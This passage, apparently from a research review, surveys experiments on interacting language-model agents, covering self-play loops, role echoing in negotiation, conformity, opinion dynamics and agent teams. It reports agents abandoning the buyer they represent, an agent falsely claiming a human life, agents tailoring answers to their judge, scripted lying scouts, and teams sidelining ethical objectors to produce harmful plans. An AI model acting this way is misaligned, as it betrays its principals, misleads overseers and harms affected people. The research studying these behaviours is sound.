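The rest of the ranking is less certain. GPT-4.1 nano appears in only one of the 17 published pairings, against GPT-4o mini, from the same developer, so its place at the bottom is weak evidence of how it would behave with another developer's model. Haiku's advantage over Qwen was too small to distinguish from zero. When Ko and Geiping averaged each model's endpoints over all topics before comparing them, the direction of influence reversed in 7 of the 17 pairs. They reasonably prefer to compare the models topic by topic, but a ranking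 that depends so much on the order of averaging is not very robust.

"Attractor" is also a loose term for what they found. In the strict sense, conversations that start in different places should converge. For five of the eight models they tested in self-play, conversations on different topics were further apart at the end than after the first turn. Each model's endpoints were still closer to each other than to those of any other model. So these are broad regions with a recognisable style, unlike the narrow state in which Opus 4 repeated "eternal" and "Namaste".

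### Repetition without an assistant

If post-training causes these loops, base models, which have had none, should not fall into them. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) connected two base models, Mistral Nemo Base and Llama 2 13B. They supplied 50 opening sentences, ten each from Wikipedia, news articles, scientific papers, novels and GPT-4o. The models then took 25 turns each, with no instructions and at most 50 tokens per reply.

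The researchers judged that 35 of the 50 conversations fell into repetition before the end. One began with a remark about train stations at night, moved on to coffee shops, and ended with a list of sentences about liking to go to the local grocery store, pharmacy, post office and so on. Once one model produced a phrase like this, both tended to keep repeating it. The other 15 avoided loops, though some wandered far from the subject or switched to code or numbers.

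So repetition doesn't require an assistant's character or two copies of the same model. It probably comes from next-word prediction itself, because when the same thing has already appeared four times in a text, the most likely continuation is often the same thing again.

The entropy of a model's next-word prediction, H = −Σ p log₂ p, measures how uncertain the prediction is. It is about 10 bits when the model gives equal probability to 1,000 words, and 0.08 bits when it gives 99% to one word and 1% to another. Repetition lowers the entropy and low entropy produces more repetition, so a repetitive loop is easier to enter than to leave. If, for illustration, a model has a 2% chance of breaking out of a loop with each message, the loop has a 67% chance of lasting for another 20 messages. If the chance of breaking out is 20%, that falls to about 1%.

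The experiment is limited because the models are small and were already old in 2025. Each saw only the other's latest message, so neither could notice that the conversation was repeating. Mythos Preview could see much more of its conversation and commented at length on the loop while remaining in it, so a lack of context does not explain its behavior.

### Where the spiritual content comes from

Repetition explains why a conversation gets stuck, but not why Opus 4 got stuck on cosmic unity rather than grocery stores. There are three main possible explanations for that.

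The assistant's trained character is the most natural explanation for the subject matter. Anthropic describes Opus 4's conversations with itself as uniformly warm, curious, enthusiastic and contemplative. It is not very surprising that two such characters, given no work and told that they are free, admire each other and discuss the one thing they obviously have in common. The large differences between Claude versions also suggest that training is responsible, as does the absence of anything spiritual from the reported behaviour of base models. The comparison with base models is loose, though, because they come from other companies and were not told that they were free. But Anthropic has trained every version of Claude to be helpful and pleasant, and only the older versions' conversations ended in bliss. "Character" is therefore too vague an explanation until someone identifies which part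 of the training changed. Anthropic may have deliberately discouraged the behaviour, or it may have disappeared as a side effect of another change.

Scott Alexander's explanation on Astral Codex Ten, that the conversations amplify a slight bias, doesn't work well for the topic of consciousness, because Opus 4 leaned strongly towards it. In an example from the Mythos Preview card, an instance of Opus 4 asks its partner in the first message what kind of consciousness it has. The explanation is more plausible for the next shift, from philosophy to mysticism, where each message could be a little more mystical than the one before.

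There is some evidence against a leaning towards spiritual matters in Opus 4. Anthropic offered the model many pairs of tasks and recorded which it chose. It found strong preferences against harmful tasks and in favour of free choice, but no consistent preference for any topic. However, the topics were broad, such as science and the humanities, and a test of which task a model picks could easily miss a bias in how it phrases things. It is also impossible to tell from Anthropic's word tables whether the spiritual language grew steadily from turn to turn, because they contain only totals for whole transcripts.

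The remaining explanation is that conversations settle unusually easily into spiritual language, because the natural reply to thanks is more thanks, to a blessing another blessing, and to silence more silence. This applies the low-entropy account to endings. It fits the early exits very well, since models that could leave did so after the thanks and never reached the bliss. It also fits the newer models, whose conversations settled into single emoji or repeated farewells. It does not explain the 13% of task-based tests in which the model abandoned unfinished work.

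These accounts are compatible, and the most plausible explanation combines them. The assistant's character determines the topic and the warm tone, and mutual agreement makes the exchange more intense. When the models have nothing left to say and no way to leave, they settle into whatever closing ritual comes most easily to them. On this view, spiritual bliss is Opus 4's version of the farewell loop, and "Namaste" serves the same purpose as the turtle. This explanation is an inference from patterns across several tests, and nobody has confirmed it by experiment.

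None of these tests shows that the models felt anything, because a transcript full of joyful words is evidence only of which words a model produces. Anthropic published the Opus 4 results in a chapter on model welfare, but said it was not confident that they offered meaningful insight into the model's welfare or moral status. It noted that it had trained its models to be helpful to users, not to report their internal states accurately. Eleos AI Research, an outside group that interviewed Opus 4 for the same system card, found that simple changes of prompt could make it declare itself a person or dismiss itself as a pattern-matching system. Claims that change so easily with context are poor evidence of a model's internal states, and thirty turns of mutual encouragement could also shape what a model says.

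Asking the model afterwards doesn't help much. When Anthropic showed Opus 4 the transcripts and asked for its interpretation, it expressed wonder, wrote that if any experience was present these were positive, joyous states, and concluded that the interactions should continue. That answer is more text from the model whose text is in question. Anthropic's September card reports that Mythos 5.1 often raises the same objection about itself, saying that it may give positive answers only because of its training.

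Several fairly cheap experiments would narrow down the possible causes of spiritual bliss. Nobody seems to have published a version of the free conversation in which a person takes one side for all 30 turns, so the partner's role is still a guess. There is also no published run of the test on Claude's base model. Such a run would separate what Claude learned from human writing from what post-training added.

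Perhaps the most useful test would be to swap speakers halfway. Two copies of Opus 4.6 could take over a conversation between two copies of Opus 4 at turn 15, when the mutual thanks have begun. If the existing text mostly determines where the conversation goes, the new speakers should move on to cosmic unity. If the models' character matters more, they should change the subject or start exchanging single emoji. The reverse swap, from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4, would show whether Opus 4 can still reach bliss when it starts from another model's small talk.

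## Two models with assigned roles, and tests that vary the partner

Free conversation gives models no task, so it shows little about how well agents do a job when they interact. Other experiments give each model a role and a goal, such as booking a hotel room from the other. Some also keep the task the same and change the partner, or change who the prompt says the partner is.

### Echoing

The largest study of assigned roles is the Salesforce one. Shekkizhar and colleagues define echoing as an agent's abandonment of its assigned role to mirror its partner, in its language or its decisions. They ran more than 2,500 conversations in four domains: hotel booking, car sales, supply-chain purchasing and medical consultation. They paired 22 customer agents with three seller agents, which makes 66 configurations. (Some of the 22 were the same model at different levels of reasoning effort.)

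GPT-4o judged every conversation that ended in a completed deal. It read the whole transcript and reported whether either agent had spoken from the other's side, and if so, which one and in which message it first did. A typical sign was a customer's agent saying "We look forward to welcoming you". Human reviewers checked 150 conversations and agreed with GPT-4o on 91% of them. But when four models judged the same sample, GPT-4o found echoing in 28% of conversations and the other three in 38–46%. The exact rates therefore depend a lot on the judge, and the published ones may be too low.

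Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64–73% of its conversations, depending on the domain, and GPT-5 in 2–10%. GPT-4o's rate was 58% in car sales but 17% in supply-chain purchasing. General ability doesn't explain these differences, because Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with a rate of 11.5%, kept to its role better than several much stronger models. Echoing was usually rarer in medical consultations, though Llama 3.1 8B's rate there was 30%.

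Reasoning before each reply reduced echoing only slightly. Reasoning models echoed in 32.8% of conversations on average, compared with 37.7% for the others, and the rates were almost identical at low, medium and high reasoning effort. In the reasoning that Shekkizhar and colleagues examined, agents seldom checked whether a message suited their role.

Customer agents echoed more than sellers did. The researchers suggest that this comes from post-training, which gives models plenty of practice at serving customers and almost none at being one. If so, "echoing" is a slightly misleading name, since the agent is returning to the assistant's usual role and not necessarily copying its partner. One of the supply-chain transcripts supports this reading. The seller's agent said it had no details of the batteries the buyer wanted. The buyer's agent, OpenAI's o3, replied, "Great news—we can meet your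 requirements", and offered 100,000 cells at $3.20 each. The seller had made no such offer for it to copy. In another case, a customer's agent was wording its last message to the hotel and referred to the hotel in its reasoning as "the user", an easy mistake to make because the hotel's messages arrive in the user's slot.

### What the buyer loses

In one hotel conversation, Gemini 2.5 Flash represented the customer and GPT-4o the hotel. The hotel's agent offered late checkout for another $20, which brought the price to $160 a night. The customer's agent answered, "Excellent! I've saved that offer for you." It then told the hotel's agent which room it would be getting and asked whether it could help with anything else. The hotel's agent confirmed the booking at $160.

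The published instructions for this scenario set the customer's limit at $150. The customer's agent gains one point for each dollar below the limit, loses one for each dollar above it, and gains three for an optional extra such as late checkout. The room earned 10 points at $140 without late checkout, and −10 + 3 = −7 points at $160 with it. The buyer therefore went over budget to pay $20 for something worth three points, and neither agent objected.

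However, the agent might have accepted the same offer while speaking as a customer. In a conversation that the paper presents as a success, Claude Sonnet 4 stayed in its role and agreed to pay $175, which is a worse result if its limit was also $150. Echoing can even favour the buyer. A car dealer's agent asked for $35,500, plus $500 for a backup camera. The buyer's agent started talking like the dealer and offered a total of $35,000 with the camera included. The dealer's agent called it a great deal, and the buyer saved $1,000.

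Shekkizhar and colleagues give examples of poor terms but don't compare average prices with and without echoing, so its typical cost to the buyer is unknown. A buyer's agent that echoes is no longer looking after the buyer's interests, so getting a good price is partly luck. A company that counted only completed deals would not notice the problem, because 93% of all the conversations ended in a deal.

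### Attempts to prevent it

Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average, and it became more likely as conversations went on. Either the length of the conversation or the closing of the deal could explain this, because the conversations lasted only about nine turns and the agents were usually closing the deal around turn 7.6. Closing calls for sentences such as "your booking is confirmed", which service assistants write routinely. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by adding several turns of haggling before the close. Echoing should then begin later if closing causes it, but at around the same turn if length does.

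More explicit instructions helped somewhat. The strongest version told the customer's agent that it was not responsible for the hotel's revenue or occupancy, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still echoed in most conversations.

The researchers also tried repeating the agent's role every few turns, which is close to the reminder test of the missing-signal account. This failed because they added the reminder to the agent's own previous message, and agents began copying it into their messages to their partners. That makes it a poor test of the account, since a reminder in a separate message might have worked better.

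The most successful measure was a reply form with two fields. The agent had to describe its role briefly in one field and write its message in the other, and the program passed only the message to the partner. With this form, echoing fell to 9%. That average covers only GPT and Claude Sonnet models, because the Gemini models could not use the form and their tools together, so it is not comparable with Gemini 2.5 Flash's 70% or the 32.8% for all reasoning models. GPT-5's rate was already about 9% or lower without the form. Still, the form adds almost no overhead, so there is little reason not to use it.

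### Telling a model who its partner is

In the echoing study, the agents' instructions did not vary by partner. Other researchers have kept the task fixed and changed only the description of the partner.

*LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) used a guessing game. Every player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others guess at random, the average is about 50 and the best guess is 33. If the others all work this out, the best guess is 22, and repeating this reasoning leads down to 0. Kim had 28 models play 50 times each against "humans", "other AI models" and "AI models like you". The opponents weren't real, and only the phrase describing them in the prompt changed.

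Of the 28 models, 21 guessed clearly lower against AI. Their median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against other AI models. Kim interprets this as self-awareness and concludes that these models rank themselves as the most rational players. The evidence for that is thin. People who play this game most often guess between 22 and 33, and two-thirds of that is 15 to 22, so 20 is a sensible guess against them. A model could make this guess based on text about earlier experiments, without any knowledge of itself. If the models were self-aware, their guesses should differ between "other AI models" and "AI models like you", but the difference was only one or two points on average, and 13 of the 21 had the same median guess for both. Kim's results do show that a word or two about the partner can change a model's choice a great deal.

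Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested the effect of telling a model that it is playing against itself. In each of 20 rounds, two players each receive 10 points and decide how many to put into a shared pot. The program multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally. Each point contributed returns only 0.8 to the player who gave it, so each player does best by keeping everything. But each gets 16 points if both give everything, and only 10 if neither gives anything.

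GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. In half of the games, the prompt described the opponent as another AI agent. In the other half, it falsely gave the opponent the model's own name. When both players had instructions to be selfish, the false name made each of the four models contribute 2.0 to 3.3 points more per round. When both had instructions to put the common good first, it made them contribute 0.4 to 2.8 points less. (One sentence in the paper gives the opposite direction for selfish players, but its table and its conclusions do not.)

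These effects were weaker in a second study, in which Long and Teplica reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the opponent's name every round and no longer asked for reasoning. Between two selfish players, the false name then changed contributions by less than 0.7 points, raising them for two models and lowering them for the other two. Long and Teplica call the differences slightly less pronounced, which seems to understate the drop. The repetition may have caused much of the original effect. In one game Sonnet 4's output mentioned "the SEVENTH reminder about the game rules".

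In another experiment, four real copies of a model played together. Sonnet 4 with the cooperative instruction gave up to 2.5 points more when the prompt said that the others were copies, the reverse of the result in the first study. Being told that a partner is a copy can therefore affect cooperation, but these experiments don't let us predict in which direction.

An agent may not know which model it is dealing with. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell from a single reply which model family had written it, choosing from a list. Average accuracy was 34% when the model that wrote the reply was old enough to have been in the guesser's training data, and 15% when it was newer. Random guessing among the study's five families would score 20%. Many models were over 90% accurate on text from their own family, but a model could achieve that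 by always naming its own family. On F1, which also penalises false matches, GPT models scored only 0.37 out of 1 at recognising GPT's mathematics solutions, and they scored lower for every other family's.

Models used a partner's name when they had it. In one test, a model explained mathematics problems to another model, which then solved them. Telling the explainer which model would solve the problems raised the accuracy of some weaker solvers by up to 10%, but made hardly any difference to the strongest. In another test, a model answered each question twice, once knowing which model would judge the answer and once without knowing. Most judges preferred the answers written for them, but when DeepSeek was both writer and judge, those answers won only 0.63 times for every loss. A checker's approval is weaker evidence of good work if the agent can tailor its work to that checker.

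None of these experiments compares how readily a model complies with a peer versus a user. This is probably the most important comparison for safety, and it would be easy to run with harmless requests.

### Bargaining for different owners

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) varied the partner itself, not only its description. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told Claude in short interviews what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee then had an agent with $100 to spend, and the agents traded on the office's Slack without consulting the employees. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. Two runs used only Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of being represented by the smaller Haiku 4.5 instead. The employees actually exchanged the goods from one all-Opus run, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

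Because the models were assigned at random, the partner's effect on the price can be measured. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. On average, Opus sellers received $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, but this gap overstates the effect of the buyer's model, presumably because the two groups of buyers bought different things.

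The owners did not seem to notice, rating Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed runs, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. Instructions to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect after Anthropic adjusted for higher asking prices. In this market, the choice of model mattered more than people's instructions. But the participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and every agent was a version of Claude. The results could differ with harder bargaining between strangers.

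Some agents also left their roles without taking on their partners'. One agent, which was arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, apologised for its delay by saying that "life got busy with moving into my new place". Anthropic suspects that the model was playing a human on the internet instead of an agent acting for a human.

Microsoft's market contained no real people or goods, which made it possible to calculate the best result available to each customer. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, had customers' agents order from agents for restaurants and contractors. A customer's benefit from a deal was

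U = V × F − P

where P is the price, and F is 1 if the deal includes everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise. V, the value of getting it all, was twice the average price of the items. Suppose a meal costs $15 on average and the customer insists on outdoor seating. The meal for $13 at a restaurant with outdoor seating is worth 30 − 13 = 17, while the same meal without it is worth −13.

When the researchers gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total benefit for customers. Agents that had to search for themselves did worse, though the leading commercial models still did better than a rule of picking the cheapest restaurant with the right menu. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet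 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, regardless of how many they could see.

All the models also strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as advantageous as a good one. This resembles the behaviour of the echoing customers, who took what the seller offered and helped to close the sale. But Bansal and colleagues compared their agents with fixed rules, not with human shoppers, so it is unclear whether dealing with another agent contributed to this behaviour. A model that picks the first acceptable offer from an agent might do the same with a human salesperson.

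### Partner and length

Experiments that change only the partner's description separate its effect from that of conversation length. Kim and Choi and colleagues compared single replies, which no earlier conversation could have influenced. Long and Teplica used 20 rounds in both conditions, and in their first study three of the four models already differed between conditions by two to three points in the first round. Neither amplification nor the missing human signal explains this first-round difference, because both need several turns to take effect. A model's behaviour can evidently depend on the prompt's description of the partner before the partner has done anything.

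The echoing and market experiments can't separate these effects. Bansal and colleagues suspect that long lists of options hurt partly because the agents hold more conversations, which fill up their context, so the number of partners and the amount of text rise together. In Project Deal, changing the model could also have changed how long the agents haggled.

To test echoing, researchers could have people play the hotel clerk in the length-matched comparison proposed earlier. Half of the clerks would correct a customer's agent that started to talk like the hotel, and half would carry on as if nothing had happened. If the agent slipped as often with human clerks as with model clerks, at least up to the first correction, the cause would be the unfamiliar role of customer rather than the model playing the clerk. The battery seller's transcript makes that outcome quite plausible. If corrected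 agents then went back to acting as customers and the others didn't, Salesforce would be right that people keep agents on track.

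## Experiments on what groups of agents come to believe

An agent in a group can follow the majority, which an agent with a single partner can't do. Following the majority helps when most of the group is right, but it can also lead the group to settle on something few of its members would have chosen alone.

### Agreement without a reason

In the simplest experiments, agents choose between meaningless options, so the question itself gives them no reason to agree. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) randomly gave each agent in a group one of two arbitrary opinions. They then picked one agent at a time, showed it every other agent's current opinion and asked it to choose again, until each agent had chosen about ten times. The agents had no memory of earlier choices, and the prompt didn't tell them to agree or offer a reward for agreeing.

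*Science Advances* published the study in 2026, and Öz (2026) reported it for the website ScienceAlert in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*. The headline refers to the largest groups, but the differences between models are clearer in smaller ones. In groups of 50 agents, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

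De Marzo and colleagues describe each model with a single number. Count one option as +1 and the other as −1, and let m be the group's average, so that m is 0.2 if 30 of 50 agents hold the first option. An agent then chooses the first option with probability

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and β is the "majority force", the strength of the model's tendency to follow the majority. If β is 0, the agent tosses a coin. If β is 1 and m is 0.2, the agent chooses the majority's option about 60% of the time, which is the share that option already has, so the majority doesn't grow. If β is 3, the figure is 77%, and a small majority soon becomes a large one.

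Full agreement requires a β of about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, or 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β also falls as the group grows. Each model therefore has a group size beyond which agreement becomes very unlikely: about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. The researchers compare these limits with the 150 to 300 people in informal human groups, but the comparison is loose because people, unlike these agents, don't normally have a complete list of everyone else's choices.

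De Marzo told Öz that conformity alone could lead individually aligned agents into stable, misaligned states. His experiment doesn't test this, because neither option was harmful or wrong. It also doesn't show whether agents would follow a majority against good evidence, because the prompt contained only the other agents' choices, and following the majority is reasonable when there is no other information.

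### How a convention forms

Agents can also agree without seeing the whole group. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had populations of 24 agents play a naming game. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each pick a name from a list of ten letters. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent then learns what the other chose. It remembers its last five rounds, but it doesn't know that it belongs to a larger population.

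Three of the four models settled on one letter within 15 rounds of play across the population, and the oldest, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of 200 agents also converged. The letters should have been equally likely to win, but some won much more often than others. When the list was the whole alphabet, individual bias explained this, since agents strongly preferred A from the start and A always won. With a list of ten letters that left out A, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 agents had no measurable preference in their first choices, but their populations still favoured particular letters.

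To find out where this bias came from, Ashery and colleagues reduced the list to Q and M. Llama 3.1 70B chose M 50.8% of the time in its first round, statistically indistinguishable from half. It then almost always kept a name that had matched and dropped one that hadn't, so M's share in the second round was still about half. In the third round it rose to 56.3%, because the model reacts differently to the same experience depending on the letter.

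| The agent's first two rounds | Chance that it plays M next |
|---|---|
| Played Q, then M, and failed to match both times | 55% |
| Played M, then Q, and failed to match both times | 85% |
| Played Q twice, matched once, then failed | 94% |
| Played M twice, matched once, then failed | 16% |

The first two percentages add up to 140 and the last two to 110, whereas each pair would add up to 100 if the model treated the two letters alike. Agents therefore play M slightly more often, so those who play it match more often and keep playing it, until the whole population plays M.

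Ashery and colleagues conclude that groups can develop a bias that their members don't have. Strictly speaking, each agent has the bias, but it appears only once the agent has a history. Developers often test for bias by asking questions in an empty context, which would miss it. A tester could find it in a single agent by supplying an invented record of two rounds.

The researchers also tested how stable a convention is by taking a population that had agreed on one name and adding agents that always used the other. An ordinary agent fails to match when it meets one of them. If this happens rarely, its memories of other interactions keep it using the old name, but if it happens often, it switches. Agents still using the old name then fail to match with it too, so the change spreads.

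The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% (one agent in 48) with Llama 3 70B to 67% with Llama 2. The name that populations tended to settle on when starting fresh was also harder to overturn, and one population of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weaker name without any committed agents. Similar experiments with people found a threshold of about 25%. A few hostile agents could therefore change a group's conventions in some cases, but one model's threshold is a poor guide to another's. Each population consisted of copies of a single model, and the models date from 2023 and 2024.

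### Mathematics and politics

Real discussions have content as well as votes. *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) simulated more than 10,000 communities that discussed either competition mathematics problems with two possible answers or political statements such as "Mandatory vaccination violates bodily autonomy". Most communities had 32 agents, all running on one of four small models. For the political statements, each agent had a persona with its own background and politics. For the mathematics problems, each agent's expertise was the worked solution to a different problem.

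The researchers connected some pairs of agents as friendly and others as unfriendly. Each agent's prompt presented messages from friendly connections as coming from sources it tended to agree with, and messages from unfriendly ones as coming from sources it tended to disagree with. In each of eight rounds, each agent read the latest messages, voted five times and sent a two-sentence message with one reason for its position. An agent's opinion was the average of its five votes, each +1 or −1.

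El and colleagues sorted communities by net opinion, which is the average of all the agents' opinions, and conviction, which is the average of the squared opinions. If half the agents are at 0.2 and half at −0.2, net opinion is 0 and conviction is only 0.04, so the community is indifferent. If half are at 1 and half at −1, net opinion is still 0 but conviction is 1, so the community is polarized. If all are at 1, both measures are 1 and the community is in consensus.

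Communities mostly started indifferent, and consensus became more common with every round. The overall share of cases in each regime means little, because the researchers set the boundaries so that all three contained the same number. They also kept only questions on which a model's answers varied, since agents that are already certain have nothing to discuss. Communities would probably start more certain on ordinary questions.

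The formula that El and colleagues fitted to these discussions is a relative of De Marzo's, with separate weights for friends and opponents:

P(sᵢ = +1) = σ(a · F + b · U + gᵢ)

Here sᵢ is agent i's next position, +1 or −1. F is the sum of the current positions of its friendly connections, and U is the same sum for its unfriendly ones. The weights a and b measure how strongly each kind of connection pulls. The agent's own leaning on the question is gᵢ, which the researchers estimate from its persona and the question. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the total into a probability. (In the paper's notation, a is β⁺ + β₀ and b is β₀ − β⁻, where β₀ is the effect of any connection, and β⁺ and β⁻ are the extra effects of friendly and unfriendly ones.)

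Suppose a is 1, b is 0.2 and gᵢ is 0. If two of an agent's three friends are in favour and one is against, F is 1. If its only unfriendly connection is in favour, U is also 1. The total is 1.2, so the agent votes in favour with a probability of 77%. For an agent with the same connections but a leaning of −1.2, the probability would be 50%.

Two hostile camps can only push each other apart if *b* is clearly negative. It was −0.47 for GPT-4o mini on political statements, but about zero or positive in the other seven combinations of model and question type. For mathematics it was positive for all four models, so agents moved slightly towards colleagues they supposedly disagreed with. Friends had much more influence, with *a* between 0.99 and 3.03, which explains why communities usually reached consensus instead of splitting. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (2026) similarly reports that none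 of five models moved away from a hostile neighbour, and that two opposed communities converged unless the researchers gave the agents a confirmation bias.

The formula predicts an agent's next position fairly well. El and colleagues scored it on a measure that gives equal weight to changes of mind and cases of no change, so always predicting no change scores 50%. The formula scored 75–86% one round ahead, and 61–77% when predicting every round from the starting positions. It also scored about 80% one round ahead for a group of 64 agents, half of them GPT-5.6 Sol and half DeepSeek V4 Flash, so it isn't limited to small models. But groups with identical agents, questions and connections often ended in different patterns, so predictions of a particular group's conclusion are unlikely to be reliable.

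### Why talk helped with one and not the other

On mathematics, with all four models, communities with a wrong majority switched to the right answer more often than communities with a right majority switched to a wrong one. When El and colleagues fitted separate weights for neighbours with right and wrong answers, the weight for a friendly neighbour was 11–17% larger if its answer was right. The difference is small, but it affects every agent in every round. Agents also moved more towards right answers than wrong ones when the answers came from unfriendly connections.

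The most likely reason is that a correct argument is easier to recognise than to find. The researchers had told agents to answer without reasoning first, so another agent's message may have contained the only reasoning an agent saw. The improvement is therefore weaker evidence that discussion helps, since a single agent might have improved as much if it had been allowed to reason first. The study doesn't include that comparison.

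Political statements have no correct answer to give one side an advantage, but opinion still moved to the right with three models. The share of communities with a right-leaning majority rose from 75% to 96% with Gemma 3n, from 52% to 67% with Qwen3.5, and from 30% to 37% with GPT-4o mini. It stayed at about 53% with Llama 3.1. The researchers balanced the statements so that agreeing with everything would not count as a political shift.

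El and colleagues suggest that interaction amplifies biases in the underlying models. This fits Gemma, which started on the right and moved further right. It fits GPT-4o mini less well, because its communities started on the left and amplification should have moved them further left. Perhaps short arguments for right-leaning positions influence the models more, whatever their initial answers. The result also comes from only 12 statements, so a few unusual ones could have had a large effect.

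An experimenter could test what causes the gain in accuracy and the political drift by having agents share only their votes, without reasons. If both effects disappeared, the arguments would be responsible for them. If only the drift remained, it would have more to do with how agents respond to votes. The fitted formula can't settle this because it doesn't account for the content of the messages. It also assumes fixed connections and agents without memory, though El and colleagues suggest trying a similar analysis on data from Moltbook.

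### Whom to believe

In all these experiments, agents were honest about their positions. Two of Anthropic's August 2026 experiments tested whether agents can tell when to believe another agent.

In one experiment, a listener makes 10 to 15 decisions about something it can't observe, such as which of two routes to take. It relies on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lies at a fixed rate. Nobody warns the listener about the liar, but the scouts' reports overlap, so the lies eventually contradict the honest scouts' reports. Anthropic compared the models with a rule of trusting every scout and a rule of ignoring a scout once two others have contradicted it. As the rate of lying increased, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 0.62, while Mythos 5's stayed near 0.85. Newer models generally did better.

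The other experiment used a "hidden profile", a type of task that psychologists developed for human groups. Suppose four agents are choosing between two job candidates. All four know the same three strengths of candidate A, and each knows one strength of candidate B that the others don't. Each agent initially prefers A because it knows three strengths of A and only one of B. But together they know four strengths of B, so B is the better choice if all the strengths are equally important. The group can only discover this if its members mention what they alone know and the others take it seriously.

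Anthropic ran 400 such episodes per model. In each, four agents discussed the options and then voted. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time. The other models' groups did so 17–36% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from chance, as would happen if they simply followed the evidence that everyone shared. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups' difficulty was in combining the facts their members held.

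Making agents more suspicious would help with the lying scout but hurt in the hidden profile. Suppose an agent's evidence favours A by 3 to 1, and a peer reports that B is better. If honest reports of this kind are right 90% of the time, the report favours B by 9 to 1, so an agent that fully trusts its peer switches to B, which is now the favourite by 3 to 1. If the agent instead thinks there is a 50% chance that the peer is reporting at random, the report favours B by only 7 to 3, and the agent stays with A by 9 to 7. Staying with A is right if the peer is the lying scout and wrong if the peer has the decisive fact.

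Agents need to be able to trust some sources more than others. The listener can use contradictions to learn which sources to trust, but agents in a group that meets only once have no track record to judge each other by. Anthropic points out that people have institutions for this, such as reputation, courts and peer review, and that agents mostly don't. Still, Mythos 5 did best on both tests, so a more capable model can improve at one without getting worse at the other.

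A lack of trust may also explain only part of the hidden-profile failure, since some agents may never mention what only they know. Anthropic notes that human groups both leave facts unshared and dismiss the ones they hear, but its published scores don't show how often its agents did each. Asking every agent to list what it knows before any discussion would be a simple way to find out, and might fix part of the problem.

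### Whether groups act less ethically

An ethical objection can get lost in the same way as a fact that only one agent knows. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 tasks in which the more profitable solution tended to be less ethical. In ten of them, a simulated consultancy advised clients on problems such as how a regional bank could increase its profits. The researchers based these ten tasks on real enforcement actions by US regulators, including one against a lender over discrimination. The other two were software projects: a news recommender that could gain views by promoting misinformation, and a system that could save money by leaving hospital patients with possible sepsis untreated.

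With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. A model graded each consultancy proposal from 1 to 7 against principles adapted from Claude's constitution, and single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams. Part of the gap came from refusals, which earned a perfect ethics score and were more common among single agents. Without refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. Human raters who saw 74 of the proposals also judged the teams' work less ethical, averaging 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.72 for single agents.

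The transcripts suggest two causes. First, a manager agent splits the work into narrow jobs, so an agent that only projects revenue or searches the web doesn't see the whole plan and has less reason to object. Second, when agents did object, their colleagues ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them, so the final proposal came from the agents that had gone along with the plan. In one software run, an agent approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation even though it had written a more balanced algorithm itself.

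Neither cause requires any agent to become less ethical during the conversation. The team uses the contributions of willing agents and leaves out the rest. An experimenter could test how much dividing the work contributes by giving one agent each narrow job separately, with no messages from colleagues, and combining the results. If the combined proposal were just as unethical as the team's, communication would not be the cause. Shen and colleagues report that adding simple forms of review did not close the gap. The structure of the team also made little difference across 90 arrangements.

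The choice of model mattered much more. The table shows the team's average ethics score minus the single agent's, with scores measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.15 | −0.01 |
| News recommendation | −0.14 | −0.14 |

With Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared in two settings. In the third, its single agents and teams both behaved better than Opus 4.1's, but the gap between single agents and teams was unchanged. Shen and colleagues found a large gap for Sonnet 4 and mostly none for two GPT models, though GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores even alone, and GPT-5 mini struggled to follow the format for sending emails. The experiments show that some groups of agents are less ethical than their members on tasks designed to bring this out, but not that groups are less ethical in general.

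### Contagion

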